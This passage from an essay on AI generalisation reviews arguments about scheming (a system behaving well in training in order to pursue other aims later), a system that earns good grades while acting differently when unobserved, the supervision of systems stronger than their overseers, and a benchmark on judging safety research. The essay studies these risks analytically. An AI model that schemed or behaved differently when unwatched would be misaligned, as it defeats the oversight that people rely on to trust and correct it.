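Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much a system learns on its own. He imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data. He attributes this to a cycle of generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them.

Selection can use outside evidence, such as the result of an experiment or a computer's check of a proof. It can also rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together. People developed mathematics for centuries without proof-checking software, and they have no equivalent software for law, military strategy or moral philosophy.

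When Byrnes wrote, he thought that publicly available models lacked the full cycle. A model might notice a mistake during a conversation, but its weights didn't change, so it didn't permanently learn the lesson. He expected future systems to overcome this, and allowed that AI might master mathematics very soon. The proofs of 2026 show he was right to allow for this. But in mathematics a computer can do the selecting, so the proofs don't show whether AI can run the same cycle in fields where it would have to rely on discernment.

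Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev. She builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a liking for sweet food and an urge to explore, tests them in the Africa of that time, and finds that they behave as she hoped. She then leaves them alone and returns today to find them drinking Coca-Cola and exploring video game worlds.

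As Ev's humans learned more, they created options that had not existed when she tested them, so they caused their own distribution shift. Byrnes thinks an AI that learns autonomously could do the same, and that its developers might be as surprised as Ev was.

Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who judge the human case more favourably because people have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day spread through space. He answers that Ev's verdict depends on exactly what she wanted, which the story leaves open. Developers should still worry that they could not have predicted the result.

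On this account, Millidge's argument works best when people stay closely involved and can give feedback on any new option a system discovers before it acts. Soares's argument is stronger when a system goes through many rounds of discovery without human feedback, because its training becomes less and less relevant to the choices it faces. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects developers to build such systems.

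How long an AI runs unsupervised is only part of this. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem ran for 88 hours, but they were looking for a proof, which a computer could check. An AI running a company for the same time could face choices that nobody had considered, with no such check. The reconciliation shows what to look at, but gives no estimate of how much autonomy is too much.

### Benchmarks as grounds for optimism

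In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) draw encouragement from how well networks generalise. They dispute an argument about *scheming*, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. According to that argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer than a genuinely well-behaved system, because many aims could motivate a schemer and only a few would make a system genuinely well behaved.

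Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks cannot generalise at all. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. A rule that gets all 992 right could give any of those sums for each of the other problems, so nearly all such rules are wrong almost everywhere else. Yet trained networks do learn to add. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and close to guessing on new data. Ordinary training could in principle have produced one of these networks, but it produced one with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

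This is a strong reply to anyone who treats all rules that fit the training data as equally likely. Some critics of the essay reply that the argument should give simple rules more weight. Suppose a simple rule has a weight of one in a thousand, and each of 1,000 complicated rules has a weight of one in a billion. The simple rule is then 1,000 times as likely as all the complicated ones together. With this kind of weighting, the counting argument correctly predicts that networks learn addition. It can still predict that they learn unintended goals, because the simplest goal that earns full reward may not be the intended one, as with "go right".

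The addition example also tests a network on new problems of the same kind, so it provides little evidence about distribution shift. For that, Belrose and Pope rely on the survey by Miller and colleagues, in which models that did better on familiar images usually did better on shifted ones. Those models still lost accuracy on the shifted images, and the relationship almost vanished for the hospital slides. The survey is good evidence that training finds patterns that hold to some extent beyond the training data, but it does not support the perhaps 0.1% or lower chance that Belrose and Pope give to scheming arising spontaneously.

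A more basic objection is that past shifts may not resemble the ones that matter. A pattern found across changes of camera, hospital and photo collection supports predictions about similar changes, but none of those tests gave a system new abilities or a reason to behave differently when nobody was checking. Salaudeen and colleagues' audit adds to this worry, since most of the benchmarks they examined did not break the misleading correlations a model might rely on.

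If this objection applied to every difference between past and future, no evidence could support a prediction. It is a serious objection when someone can name a specific link that a new situation would break. In CoinRun, it was the link between the coin and the end of the level. For advanced AI, one candidate is the link between behaving well and being graded. A system whose goal is to behave well and one whose only goal is a good grade can earn the same reward throughout training, and tests on photographs from a new source would not distinguish them.

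### Supervising systems stronger than their supervisors

Generalisation also matters for plans to control advanced systems. People can reward good behaviour only where they can recognise it. If a system writes a program too complicated for anyone to check, its developers have to hope that the honesty and care it learned on simpler programs will carry over. The behaviour only has to stay as good as it was in training, but it has to do so on harder tasks, which is a demanding form of the difficulty comparison. The weak-to-strong experiments offer limited reassurance, because the students usually beat their teachers but also copied some of their mistakes.

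Developers could instead ask AI systems to help with the supervision, or to do safety research that would improve it. The systems would then need good judgement on questions whose answers no program can check. Pope made such judgement a condition for learning beyond the data, and it is close to what Byrnes means by discernment.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested one part of this ability, namely whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

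Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident. The final test uses only such judgements, and only where the two scores differ by at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The human figure is approximate because the team often had to compare scores from different people, as no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For the 50 pairs in which one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, as Baig and colleagues report in a summary of the work.

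Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If both percentages come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. This may be partly because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

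### What 92 pairs can show

If the 92 pairs were independent, a model that guesses would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. It was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had been guessing independently, the highest score would have been about 60% on average. The pairs are not fully independent, since one proposal can appear in up to ten of them, and this makes chance results more variable still. Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. Its score also rose with more reasoning when it scored proposals one at a time.

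The gap between models and people is better established. If a model truly agreed with the labels 77% of the time, it would score 60% or less on 92 independent pairs in fewer than one test in 1,000. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models at general agentic tasks but scored near chance on this test.

The test measures agreement with a small group of researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. A reader commented on *TASTE* that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might judge differently with more time and information.
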